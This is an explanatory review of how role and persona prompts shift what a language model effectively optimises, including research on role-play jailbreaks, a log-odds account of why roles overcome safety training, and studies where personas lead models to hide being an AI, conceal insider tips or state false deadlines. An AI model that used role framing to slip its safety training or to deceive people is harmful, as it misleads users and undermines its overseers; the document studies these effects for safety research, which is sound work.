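# How role and persona framing changes what a language model effectively optimises

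## What a role prompt is and what "objective shaping" means

A role prompt is text that gives a language model an identity, such as a doctor, a villain or a puzzle solver. A shop might use one to make its chatbot sound like the shop, and a teacher might use one to create a patient tutor. Steering a model this way is called role framing. A related method, scenario framing, describes the situation the model is in, such as a game, a test or a simulation. Both change the style of the answers, which is usually all the writer intended. Both can also change which answer the model gives, on points the prompt doesn't mention and sometimes against the model's safety training.

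Suppose two copies of one model receive the same data sheet for a cordless vacuum cleaner with strong suction and a battery that runs for 18 minutes. One prompt tells the model that it is a salesperson for the manufacturer, and the other that it is an adviser at a consumer association. Both then ask for a short description without mentioning the battery. The adviser's description will probably put the 18 minutes near the top. The salesperson's will probably dwell on the suction and may leave the battery out, so a buyer could pay without knowing about it. Every sentence in both descriptions can still be true, and neither prompt asked for the difference.

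Real experiments with sales roles are cruder than this. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, gave a small OpenAI model the same invented product facts under two sets of instructions, one for a general assistant and one for a sales representative. In the five scenarios with complete results, the sales version proposed a concrete next step every time and the assistant version did so twice. Each picked the right product in three. These results are only illustrative because there was one answer per condition, and the sales prompt had explicitly asked for a next step, so the gap shows the model following instructions. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, came closer to the battery problem by having small models play a salesperson who knows a product's strengths and flaws. They found that the more honest agents scored worse on sales.

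### How a role gets into the answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of text. The result is a base model, a conditional probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. Predicting well takes more than grammar. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he has long been pursuing himself, and a plausible continuation of the story depends on what each of them wants.

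A base model will continue almost any text, including a toxic one. In the second stage, post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the parameters so that the replies they prefer become more likely. Some of this training rewards helpfulness, which includes following instructions, and some rewards safety, which includes refusing requests such as one for help building a weapon. The two can conflict, and a role prompt can influence which one prevails. After post-training, the model plays a helpful character, the Assistant persona, unless the prompt calls for something else. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects this character from the many already available after pretraining and refines it.

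A finished model can be given a role in either the system prompt or the user prompt. The system prompt comes first and is usually written by the company that runs the service. Users often never see it. The user prompt is what the user types. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) put its personas in the user prompt instead.

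A deployed model is not being trained while it answers, so its parameters stay fixed, and the salesperson and the adviser are the same network. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model produces each token. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule then picks one token, which is added to the text. Because the role comes near the start of the text, it influences every word that follows. Its influence can also build up, because once the first sentence has praised the suction, the next one has to fit both the role and the sales pitch already under way.

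### The model as role-player

The idea that a prompt selects a character is older than ChatGPT. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that a model can predict text better by inferring who probably wrote it, including what that author believes and wants, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes next. As part of the evidence, Andreas ran a toy experiment with 10,000 generated articles for an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small network learned to predict the articles without ever seeing an author label. Partway through an article, the author's type could be predicted from the network's internal state 98% of the time. When Andreas set that state to the average for authors of the first type, the network wrote that type's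 statements 89% of the time.

The toy network's output as a whole did not reflect a single set of beliefs, but the right starting state made it write like one consistent author. On this account, a role prompt is a very strong hint about the author. Andreas conceded that real models infer authors much less cleanly than the toy network did.

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) distinguished more sharply between the simulator (the model) and the simulacra (the characters that appear in its text). Janus argued that a good enough predictor can simulate agents that pursue any objective, so a character's goals reveal little about the goals of the network, if it has any. The essay also rejected the idea that the model is like an actor who wants to play roles well. It argued that an agent that valued correct prediction should make its text easier to predict and resist interruption,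 but that pretraining gives no incentive for either because the model's output is never used during training.

That argument fits base models better than it fits assistants. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that janus was writing in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning in post-training does score the model's own replies, so it could in principle give the model preferences about what those replies lead to. Marks and colleagues broadly share the role-play view but leave open whether a modern model has any agency apart from the Assistant character.

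Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, turned the idea into advice on how to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They compared a chatbot to an improviser, who settles the character along the way, and illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has "thought of" an object hasn't actually chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that fits the earlier replies just as well.

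Shkolnikov later ran a similar test on two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When instructed to choose secretly among ten options, the models later gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they assigned it about 99.9% of the probability. A role prompt constrains a model's answers in the same way, because it is also a commitment that someone has written into the text.

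Shanahan and colleagues denied that the model has beliefs or goals of its own, but they saw that this stops being reassuring once a chatbot can, for example, send email. The person who receives the email has much less reason to care whether the chatbot is actually acting for itself or playing a character that acts for itself. In such cases, asking which outcomes the model's choices favour is more useful than asking what the character is like inside.

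### Rankings of outcomes

A model's effective objective is the ranking of outcomes that best predicts its choices in a given context. The term doesn't imply that the model represents this ranking or cares about it, and "optimising" likewise describes a pattern in the choices. In the vacuum cleaner case, the adviser's choices fit a ranking that puts an informed buyer above a completed sale, while the salesperson's choices fit the opposite ranking.

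Researchers can estimate such rankings. Gilg and colleagues repeatedly showed a model two tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which to carry out. They then fitted a number, called a utility, to each task so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Under a prompt for an evil persona, the utilities correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default Assistant. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, includes utilities for disclosing a hidden flaw in a product and for hiding a defect to close a deal. Models that more strongly preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones lied less often in the main test. The correlation was moderate, and the analysis left out models whose choices no utility function predicted with at least 80% accuracy, which may have no meaningful effective objective.

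A model's choices also reflect more than its preferences. A model that overfishes a shared lake in a game may put its own catch first, or it may fail to plan beyond the current round. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore uses play in three such games to estimate how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It jointly estimates how the model falls short of acting on those weights, for example through short planning or a habit of repeating its last move. Persona prompts shifted the weights broadly in the intended direction, though unevenly across models and games. Preferences measured with standard questionnaire-style tasks did not reliably predict play, which is a good reason to tie an effective objective to a context rather than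 treat it as a fixed trait.

Objective shaping is a working term, not an established one, for a change in the effective objective that a frame causes. In instruction following, by contrast, the model does what the prompt asks, and the choices the prompt leaves open stay as they were. The baseline for comparison is the default policy, which is how the model acts in the same situation without the role. For shopping questions, the default seems close to the adviser role. Tannenbaum searched 56 older ChatGPT-type conversations in which the user explicitly wanted to buy something. Phrases of caution or qualification appeared in 32 of the first replies, and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart". Keyword search is imprecise, but the tendency toward caution is clear enough.

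When a role changes a model's behaviour, the model may be ranking outcomes differently, which is objective shaping, or it may only be following instructions. Tannenbaum's next steps belong under instruction following, because the prompt requested them. The missing battery looks like objective shaping. A sceptic can reply that "you are a salesperson" is itself an instruction, short for "present this product in a good light", and that the model only filled in what the word implies. Often the two sides disagree only about how much a role implies.

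*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell what a role prompt requires. Diep asked sixteen open-weight models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three related questions. With no role, or with a plain assistant role, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When given the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, classical musician or small business owner, they did so in 36.2%, and some described medical training that never took place. The role prompts did not forbid honest answers, but they supplied a human biography, including 25 years of experience for the neurosurgeon, and staying in character is a fair reading of such a prompt.

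Diep then added a sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. Disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A good part of the nondisclosure therefore probably came from models that took the role as an order to keep up the pretence. Even with the added sentence, disclosure stayed below its level without a role, and the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining gap came from a changed ranking or from models still following that perceived order.

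A role can change a model's judgement even when the prompt says it should not. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models read 3,575 company filings and rate the evidence from −1 (bad for the share price) to +1 (good). The instructions defined this score as a neutral reading that should not depend on the role, but it still shifted by 0.20 on average for the four roles with the strongest effects. Models given the role of a short seller, an investor who profits when a price falls, rated the filings more negatively. Some of the shift could have come from roles leading the models to different passages, but 69% of it remained when every role received identical passages.

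The score moved even though the prompt said it should not, which plain instruction following does not explain. However, the models had been told both to be a short seller and to be neutral, and may have compromised between the two. The same attitude also had a much weaker effect when the prompt attributed it to the user instead of the model. When the researchers described the user as an investor worried about losses and kept the model as a neutral analyst, the shift was a median of 73% smaller than with the short-seller role.

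A role that names a goal does not necessarily make the model's choices serve that goal. Shkolnikov had two models play a trading system that had profited from an inside tip, and measured how strongly they favoured concealing the tip when someone asked about it. Adding the objective of maximising quarterly returns made concealment more likely. If the models had been pursuing returns, the objective should have made concealment less likely in versions where concealment forfeited the profit. It still made concealment more likely in those versions, though the effect shrank from 12 percentage points to 3 in one model and from 9 to 4 in the other. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the checks did not adequately confirm that the models had registered the payoffs. The result tentatively suggests that the profit-seeking role made the models more inclined to conceal the tip, partly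 independently of whether doing so was profitable.

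## How a role competes with safety training

A role can call for an answer that safety training discouraged. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training sometimes fails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that a model's developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on a role, and researchers in 2026 still use the paper's terms to explain them.

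### Two failures of safety training

A model has competing objectives when its safety training conflicts with what the rest of its training rewards, such as predicting text well and following instructions. For example, a novelist might have a model play a corrupt doctor for three pages before a patient in the story asks for a prescription that no real doctor should write. The corrupt answer is the natural next line and follows the novelist's instructions. Safety training may favour stepping out of the story, especially if the answer would contain details that someone could use.

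Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can handle an input but its safety training does not carry over to it. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to answer requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse them in that form. In the novelist's case, the model might have practised refusing only when users asked plain questions in their own voice. It would then have no tendency to refuse to write the prescription. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this failure to limited safety training data, which can lead a model to learn patterns specific to that data. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which safety tuning on some categories of prompt made a model more vulnerable to most of the others.

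Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all now several generations old. They tried about 30 attacks on 32 harmful prompts from the companies' own safety testing, then ran the three strongest on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 more prompts they had not looked at while designing the attacks. They reported success on over 96% of the prompts evaluated, including all of the original 32. That figure counts a prompt if any attack tried on it worked, so it is closer to a persistent attacker's success rate than to that of a typical attempt. It also counts any on-topic answer as a success, even an inaccurate one.

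The controls are better evidence for the explanation than the headline figure is. Wei and colleagues changed the text that two of the attacks added to a request, in ways that should have removed the conflict. GPT-4's compliance fell to roughly its level for the same requests with nothing added, so the content of the added text mattered, not just its presence. The evidence was still indirect, because the researchers could not look inside the models or see how the companies had trained them.

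Role-play attacks that often worked on GPT-4 never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. But Claude also refused a harmless request when it was framed with the same roles, and other kinds of attack still worked. The training seems to have taught Claude to refuse the role-play format regardless of the request.

### The conflict as a formula

A common kind of post-training makes it possible to write the conflict down. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving a reference model, developers start from an earlier version of the model, usually one that has learned to imitate good answers. The model being tuned writes an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward r(x, y), which is higher for answers that people prefer. If only the reward counted, the model could drift into strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore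 subtract a penalty that grows as the tuned model's probabilities, p, move away from the reference model's probabilities, p₀. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a large β keeps the tuned model close to the reference, while a small one lets the reward dominate.

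The best possible p has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side p\*, the objective rearranges to β · log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p\*, so p\* maximises the objective. The ideal tuned model's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

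Now take two answers to the same harmful request, one that complies and one that refuses. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

log [p(comply) / p(refuse)] = log [p₀(comply) / p₀(refuse)] + [r(comply) − r(refuse)] / β

The left side is the log-odds of complying, which are zero when both answers are equally likely and negative when refusal is more likely. The reference term on the right is the log-odds in the reference model. The reward term is the adjustment made by reinforcement learning, which is negative if training rewarded refusal more than compliance. The equation also holds for whole groups of complying and refusing answers if every answer within a group earns the same reward.

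A role becomes part of the prompt, so it can change either term. It can raise the reference term for a compliant answer, because compliance is a more natural continuation of a text in which the character would comply. If the reward term stays the same, the result is competing objectives, with the role making compliance more likely and safety training making it less likely. A role can also cause mismatched generalisation, in which the reward term shrinks toward zero because the adjustment the model learned on ordinary requests only partly carries over to requests made inside a role.

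This mapping is an idealisation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the same solution applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking that an answer is correct, but notes that practical algorithms only approximate it. The formula also describes a model that has reached the best trade-off for every possible prompt, whereas training covers a sample of prompts and the model has to generalise to the rest.

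The two failures are also harder to separate than the two terms. The reward usually includes helpfulness, so a role that makes compliance look more helpful creates a conflict between helpfulness and safety within the reward term. The reference model may already have learned some refusals by imitation, and those refusals can also fail to carry over to a role.

There is some evidence that influences on a model's character do add up in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with an open-weight 8-billion-parameter model. They tested five personas, such as a narcissist and a moral nihilist, by asking the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain statements. The model was initially unlikely to give the personas' answers. They varied how many in-character answers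 the prompt contained, up to 128, and how strongly they steered the model's internal activity toward or away from the persona.

Bigelow and colleagues then described the log-odds of an in-character answer as the sum of the model's starting tendency, a term that grew with the number of examples at a diminishing rate, and a term proportional to the strength of the steering. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The sum also explains why the model's answers changed slowly, then abruptly, and then levelled off as examples accumulated. A change in log-odds has little effect on a probability near 0 or 1 and a large effect in between. The experiment used many examples, whereas a role prompt may have a single line, and it measured agreement with statements, not refusals. It therefore supports the form of the equation more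 than its application to safety training.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model by default complies with 1% of some type of harmful request, which is odds of 1 to 99. A role then multiplies the odds of complying by 20, which adds about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) to the log-odds. The odds become 20 to 99, so the model now complies 20 times in 119, or about 17% of the time. The same role has a very different effect on other defaults.

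| Compliance by default | Odds by default | Odds with the role | Compliance with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 20 to 9,999 | about 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 | about 95% |

The same role therefore has the most effect where the default is weak. It adds 45 percentage points to a default of 50% but only about a fifth of a point to a default of 0.01%. The gain would be largest at a default of about 18%, which the role would raise to about 82%.

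A fifth of a percentage point can still matter if someone keeps trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the model with the strongest default would have about a 10% chance of giving at least one harmful answer without the role, and about an 86% chance with it. A model that looks safe in a test of a few hundred prompts could fail regularly once millions of people use it.

The arithmetic also affects how to interpret experiments that build up a role piece by piece. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and task instructions, and tested every combination on four open-weight models. They found that a piece with little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with the others. Some of this would happen even if each piece added a fixed amount to the log-odds, because one piece can move the model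 from a firm refusal into a range where the next piece changes the probability more. Effects measured in percentage points therefore can't show by themselves that the pieces interact beyond adding to the log-odds.

### What a role can add

In the formula, a role is a number, but quite different things in the prompt can produce that number. One is the need to stay in character, as when Diep's models kept pretending to have human careers. Playing a character well includes giving the answers that character would give.

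A role can also come with a goal, such as the quarterly returns that Shkolnikov's trading system had to maximise. Or it can come with a stake (something to gain or lose), as with the short sellers in the study by Asaad and colleagues. The prompts asked for neither concealment nor gloomy ratings, but both fit how people usually write about ambitious traders and short sellers. In the formula, loyalty, goals and stakes all fit most naturally in the reference term.

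A licence, which presents the character or the user as entitled to do something otherwise off limits, is harder to classify. For example, a prompt might describe a security professional with permission to attack a client's system. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), models from four providers each attempted such an attack 100 times, on a target set up for the purpose, after a prompt described the work as authorised testing. None of the 400 runs ended in a refusal over the content. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for one model, but an audit traced all 91 of those events to capacity failures at the provider. The models might have accepted the same task without the licence, so the result doesn't show how much the licence contributed.

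Licences are also hard to handle because many of them are true. Testing a client's system with permission is ordinary work, and a well-trained model should be more willing to help with it than with an unauthorised break-in. The reward term should therefore shrink when the licence is real, but the same change is a safety failure when the licence is false, and the text may be identical in both cases.

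Finally, a role can discourage the model from breaking character. A prompt may set an explicit penalty, for instance as a rule of a game. More often, the pressure comes from the text itself. After several replies in one voice, a sudden refusal in another is an unlikely continuation, and pretraining trained the model to avoid those. Wei and colleagues argued similarly that once a single reply has started to comply, pretraining strongly favours continuing. The pressure to stay in role can therefore grow during a conversation even if the role prompt never changes.

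### Whether larger models escape the conflict

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not be enough to solve competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. They attributed competing objectives to the training objective, which includes a penalty for departing from the reference model at any size. Mismatched generalisation could even get worse, since a larger model acquires new abilities that safety training then has to cover. They found signs of this in their tests, where GPT-4 could read and sometimes answer harmful requests in unusual forms that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand. Role-play attacks, however, worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

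As long as rewards are finite, the exponential factor in the formula is never zero, so every answer the reference model might give keeps some probability after training. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) started from a similar point. They treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, with a small weight α on the ill-behaved part. A prompt can raise that weight if it contains text that the ill-behaved part is more likely to produce, because such text is evidence for that part.

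If each sentence of such text adds at least a fixed amount to the log-odds on average, a long enough prompt can overcome any α above zero. Within this framework, Wolf and colleagues proved that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still bring it back. Making the behaviour rarer means the prompt has to be longer, but the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The theorem requires the two parts to be distinct enough, and it covers only the model, not any filters a company puts around it.

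Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argued that the penalty itself keeps the model able to give harmful answers, and tried to fix this by changing the reference. For harmful training prompts, they calculated the reference probabilities with a request to follow ethical standards added to the start of the prompt, so that the penalty held the tuned model close to a safer reference. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack) fell from 42.0% to 36.95%, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. Safety got worse when they added the same request to harmless prompts too. Changing the reference term evidently helps, but in this case the attack success rate was still about seven-eighths of what it had been.

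Direct comparisons of large and small models mostly support Wei and colleagues. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had received explicit safety training, though they did learn from fewer examples when trained on attacks. Among small language models, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average attack success (+0.11). The larger models did worse against two attacks that used meaningful text, possibly because they understood the attacks better.

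*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found slightly more evidence that larger models are safer. Across seven open-weight models, attacks tended to succeed less often on the larger ones (correlation −0.64). With so few models, though, this correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters resisted attacks better than a Mistral model with 7 billion.

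These models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in frontier models' resistance to attacks from a public competition. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described the same data as showing a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, and attributed most of the progress to effort and investment.

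The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a system released six months later. They still broke every system they tested. The institute credits several companies' gains to new safety training, faster repair of known weaknesses and separate programs that monitor conversations. A monitor that blocks a harmful answer doesn't change the model's own log-odds, so some of these gains didn't resolve the conflict between the role and safety training.

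Scale may eventually help models resist attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) modelled the log-odds of a successful attack as a linear function of the capability gap between attacker and target. If this relationship holds, a human attacker whose skill stays the same will become less successful as models improve. But the attackers in the study were language models, and a person who can use a better model as an assistant doesn't have to fall behind.

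By July 2026, some leading systems were very hard to break with known methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared four of them under identical conditions. The testers used more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each model. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. They found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while searches costing more than $14,200 found none for the other two.

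The claim that scale alone won't remove the conflict has held up well. All four systems were leading models of the same period, so the gap between them probably reflects their developers' safety work more than model size. Wei and colleagues also suggested that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training. This is now harder to judge, because two systems withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, but the test used a basic set of attacks and FAR.AI describes passing it as a minimum standard.

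### Why the odds moved

The formula can describe how far a role moved a model without revealing the cause. In the invented example, suppose the reference model would comply half the time, so the default compliance rate of 1% comes entirely from a reward term of about −4.6. A role could raise compliance to 17% either by pushing the reference model's odds of complying to 20 to 1 while the reward term stays at −4.6, or by shrinking the reward term to −1.6 while the reference model stays at even odds. The model's answers would look the same in both cases, but the remedy might be a safer reference model in the first and more role-play examples in safety training in the second.

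When role play overcame a refusal in the experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, harmful and harmless requests still produced different internal activity while the models read them, but the difference was much smaller where the answer began. The role had therefore evidently done more than hide the harm from the model. These results don't show whether the role changed which outcomes the model's choices favour, or whether the model complied because it took the harmful answer to be what the role instructed.

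## Telling a changed objective from a followed instruction

Suppose a gym uses a language model to answer members who want to cancel. The prompt tells the model it is a retention specialist whose job is to persuade members to stay, and includes a record showing that a half-price offer runs until the end of the month. When a member asks how long they have to decide, the model says the offer ends tonight. Without the role, it gives the right date. The role evidently caused the false answer, but it may not have changed the model's effective objective.

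### Five explanations for one false answer

The simplest explanation is that the model was following an instruction in the prompt, perhaps to say "tonight" or to create a sense of urgency, which would have nearly the same effect.

The role may instead have changed how the model interpreted the situation. The model may have treated the record as out of date, or the conversation as a staff training exercise with no real member.

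The role may also have changed what the model took its job to be. In task reinterpretation, a frame changes what counts as success, so a forbidden act looks like part of the job. If the model takes false deadlines to be a normal part of retention work, it would count saying "tonight" as doing that work well.

Or the role may have changed how much weight the model gave to different outcomes. In that case, the model had the correct date and nothing in the prompt suggested that the job included lying, but its choices now favoured keeping the membership over informing the member.

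Finally, the model's safety training may have taught it not to deceive people, but only in conversations without a sales role, a failure known as mismatched generalisation.

Of these, only the change in weights is clearly a case of objective shaping. When a model follows an instruction, the choices that the instruction leaves open stay the same. A changed belief can also leave the model's ranking of outcomes intact. For example, a model that prioritises keeping members informed could still say "tonight" if it believed it was in an exercise that misleads nobody.

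Mismatched generalisation can lead to either a followed instruction or a changed objective. If the model lies only when the prompt asks it to, it is following instructions with a safeguard missing. If it also starts to deceive members unasked, the ranking that best predicts its choices has changed. This counts as objective shaping because the definition of an effective objective doesn't depend on the cause inside the model.

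Task reinterpretation is the borderline case, because whether the objective has changed depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe them as "job done well" and "job done badly", the model ranks them the same way with and without the role, and only its understanding of the job has changed. If we describe them as "member informed" and "member misled", the ranking has reversed. The second description is the one that matters to the member, but the first suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell the model what the job doesn't include.

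### A test for each explanation

The first test is to remove the role, keep everything else the same and rerun the choice. If the answer is still "tonight", the role wasn't responsible. If the answer changes, more specific tests can narrow down the reason.

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Stop requesting the lie, but leave it possible | The lie disappears |
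| Changed belief | Keep the role and correct the belief | The lie disappears |
| Task reinterpretation | State that false deadlines are not part of the job | The lie disappears |
| Changed weights | Change what the lie gains or costs | The lie becomes more or less common to match |
| Mismatched generalisation | Compare requests for the lie with requests for a true deadline | The model complies about equally often with both |

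Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. Diep ran a test similar to the one for task reinterpretation, telling a model playing a neurosurgeon to answer honestly about its true nature. The model then admitted to being an AI three times as often. But the added sentence was also a new instruction, and a model with changed weights might have obeyed it too. Correcting a belief is inconclusive for a different reason, since the model may not accept the correction. Truth probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, can partly check whether it did.

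The most direct way to test a ranking of outcomes is to vary the stakes. The researchers might tell the gym model that the member is moving abroad and will leave whatever the model says, so lying can't save the membership. A model whose choices favour kept memberships should then lie less. In a similar test of Shkolnikov's trading models, the profit-seeking role still made concealment more likely when concealment forfeited the profit, which is evidence against a ranking based on profit.

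A stakes test also needs a control for wording. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models toward one of two personality types, "thinking" (logic and consistency) or "feeling" (personal values). The models then chose between gambles with stated probabilities and prizes. Adding each gamble's average payoff left the stakes unchanged, because the average follows from the numbers already given. Yet the thinking version of an 8-billion-parameter model changed 82.5% of its choices, and the feeling version changed 50.0%. If a model behaves differently after someone edits the payoffs, it may therefore be responding to the new wording rather than the new stakes.

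### Crossing the role with the request

Researchers can combine two of the tests in one experiment. Half of the gym prompts include the role and half don't. Within each half, some prompts tell the model to say falsely that the offer ends tonight, while others don't mention a deadline, though the model can still make one up. The numbers below are invented and give the share of conversations in which the model states the false deadline.

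| | Lie only available | Lie requested |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 2% | 40% |
| Role that only strengthens instruction following | 2% | 75% |
| Role that changes the ranking of outcomes | 8% | 75% |

The two roles look identical when the prompt requests the lie, and the difference appears only when nobody asks for it. An attack success rate covers only prompts that request the lie, so it can't tell the roles apart.

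In the bottom row, the role multiplies the odds of lying by nearly the same amount whether the lie is only available (about 4.3) or the prompt requests it (about 4.5). The effect might seem to be mostly obedience because the role adds 35 percentage points to requested lies and only 6 to unrequested ones.

Detecting small effects on unrequested acts also takes large samples. With 100 conversations in each cell, the experimenters would expect about 2 unrequested lies without the role and 8 with it, a gap that could plausibly be chance. With 1,000 conversations in each cell, they would expect about 20 and 80, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. A real increase would rule out only the explanations that depend on a request. A changed belief, a reinterpreted task and changed weights would each produce more unrequested lies, so the experimenters would still need the other tests to distinguish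 between them.

Roles often make models worse at following precise instructions, contrary to the assumption in the middle row that a role makes a model more obedient. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that a persona improved most models' overall scores for carrying out tasks, but accuracy on a strict measure of instruction following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in eight sets of model results. A general increase in obedience can't explain that drop, although a model could still be obeying the role while neglecting the rest of the prompt.

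Liu and colleagues actually ran a similar experiment, varying both a trained tendency and the prompt. Their models chose between machines that gave rewards, and the researchers measured how often the models picked the machine with fewer previous results. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model picked it 74.3% of the time, and the version trained towards a feeling style picked it 31.3% of the time. When the prompt asked for a thinking style, those rates rose to 78.6% and 66.3%.

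The prompt therefore shrank the gap between the two models from 43 points to 12. Liu and colleagues emphasise that trained tendencies persist under opposing instructions. This one did, but the prompt removed most of the difference, and in another of their examples it reversed the tendency. The baseline also needs the same prompt, because anyone who saw only the trained model move from 31.3% to 66.3% could easily conclude that the prompt had nearly restored the default, without noticing that it had moved the default too.

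### Replaying choices without the role

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of removing a role and replaying the choice. The researchers stopped 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts between 50% and 70% of the way through. Six models then played the main characters from that point, with nobody directing the plot. Each character had a persona describing its traits, values, relationships and goals. The researchers checked beforehand that none of the models showed signs of knowing the texts.

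They described a character's behaviour as the product of two factors:

p(action | persona, story) ∝ q(action | persona, story) · w(action | story)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor q is how strongly the persona calls for an action, and w is how readily the model produces that action regardless of the persona. Which action the model takes depends only on the persona if w is the same for every action, and only on w if the persona favours no action over another. If w is zero for some action, the model won't take that action under any persona.

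This formula assumes that the model's own factor stays fixed under every persona, whereas in the formula for safety training a role could change either term. In practice w is unlikely to be exactly zero, but a tiny value has much the same effect in a single replay. Zhang and colleagues used their formula to organise the measurements and did not estimate the two factors separately.

The measurements cover decision points, where a character makes a choice with consequences. A judge model sorted each action into one of five levels of force: yielding, holding, pressing on, opposing someone openly, and crossing a line through force, threats, coercion, theft, deception or rule-breaking. The judge also read the persona and the situation without seeing the action, and named the level the persona called for, plus a neighbouring level if the persona clearly supported it. The researchers then deleted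 the persona, kept the character's name, location, memories and the story so far, and had the same model choose again.

Adherence is the share of decision points at which the model chose an action at a level the persona supported. Efficacy is the share at which it did so and also chose a different level without the persona. In one story, the lady of a manor orders two visitors, Caspar and Nell, to wait in separate rooms. Caspar refuses, which fits his persona's loyalty to his companions. Without the persona, the model has him walk toward his assigned room while looking for exits. That decision counts toward both adherence and efficacy.

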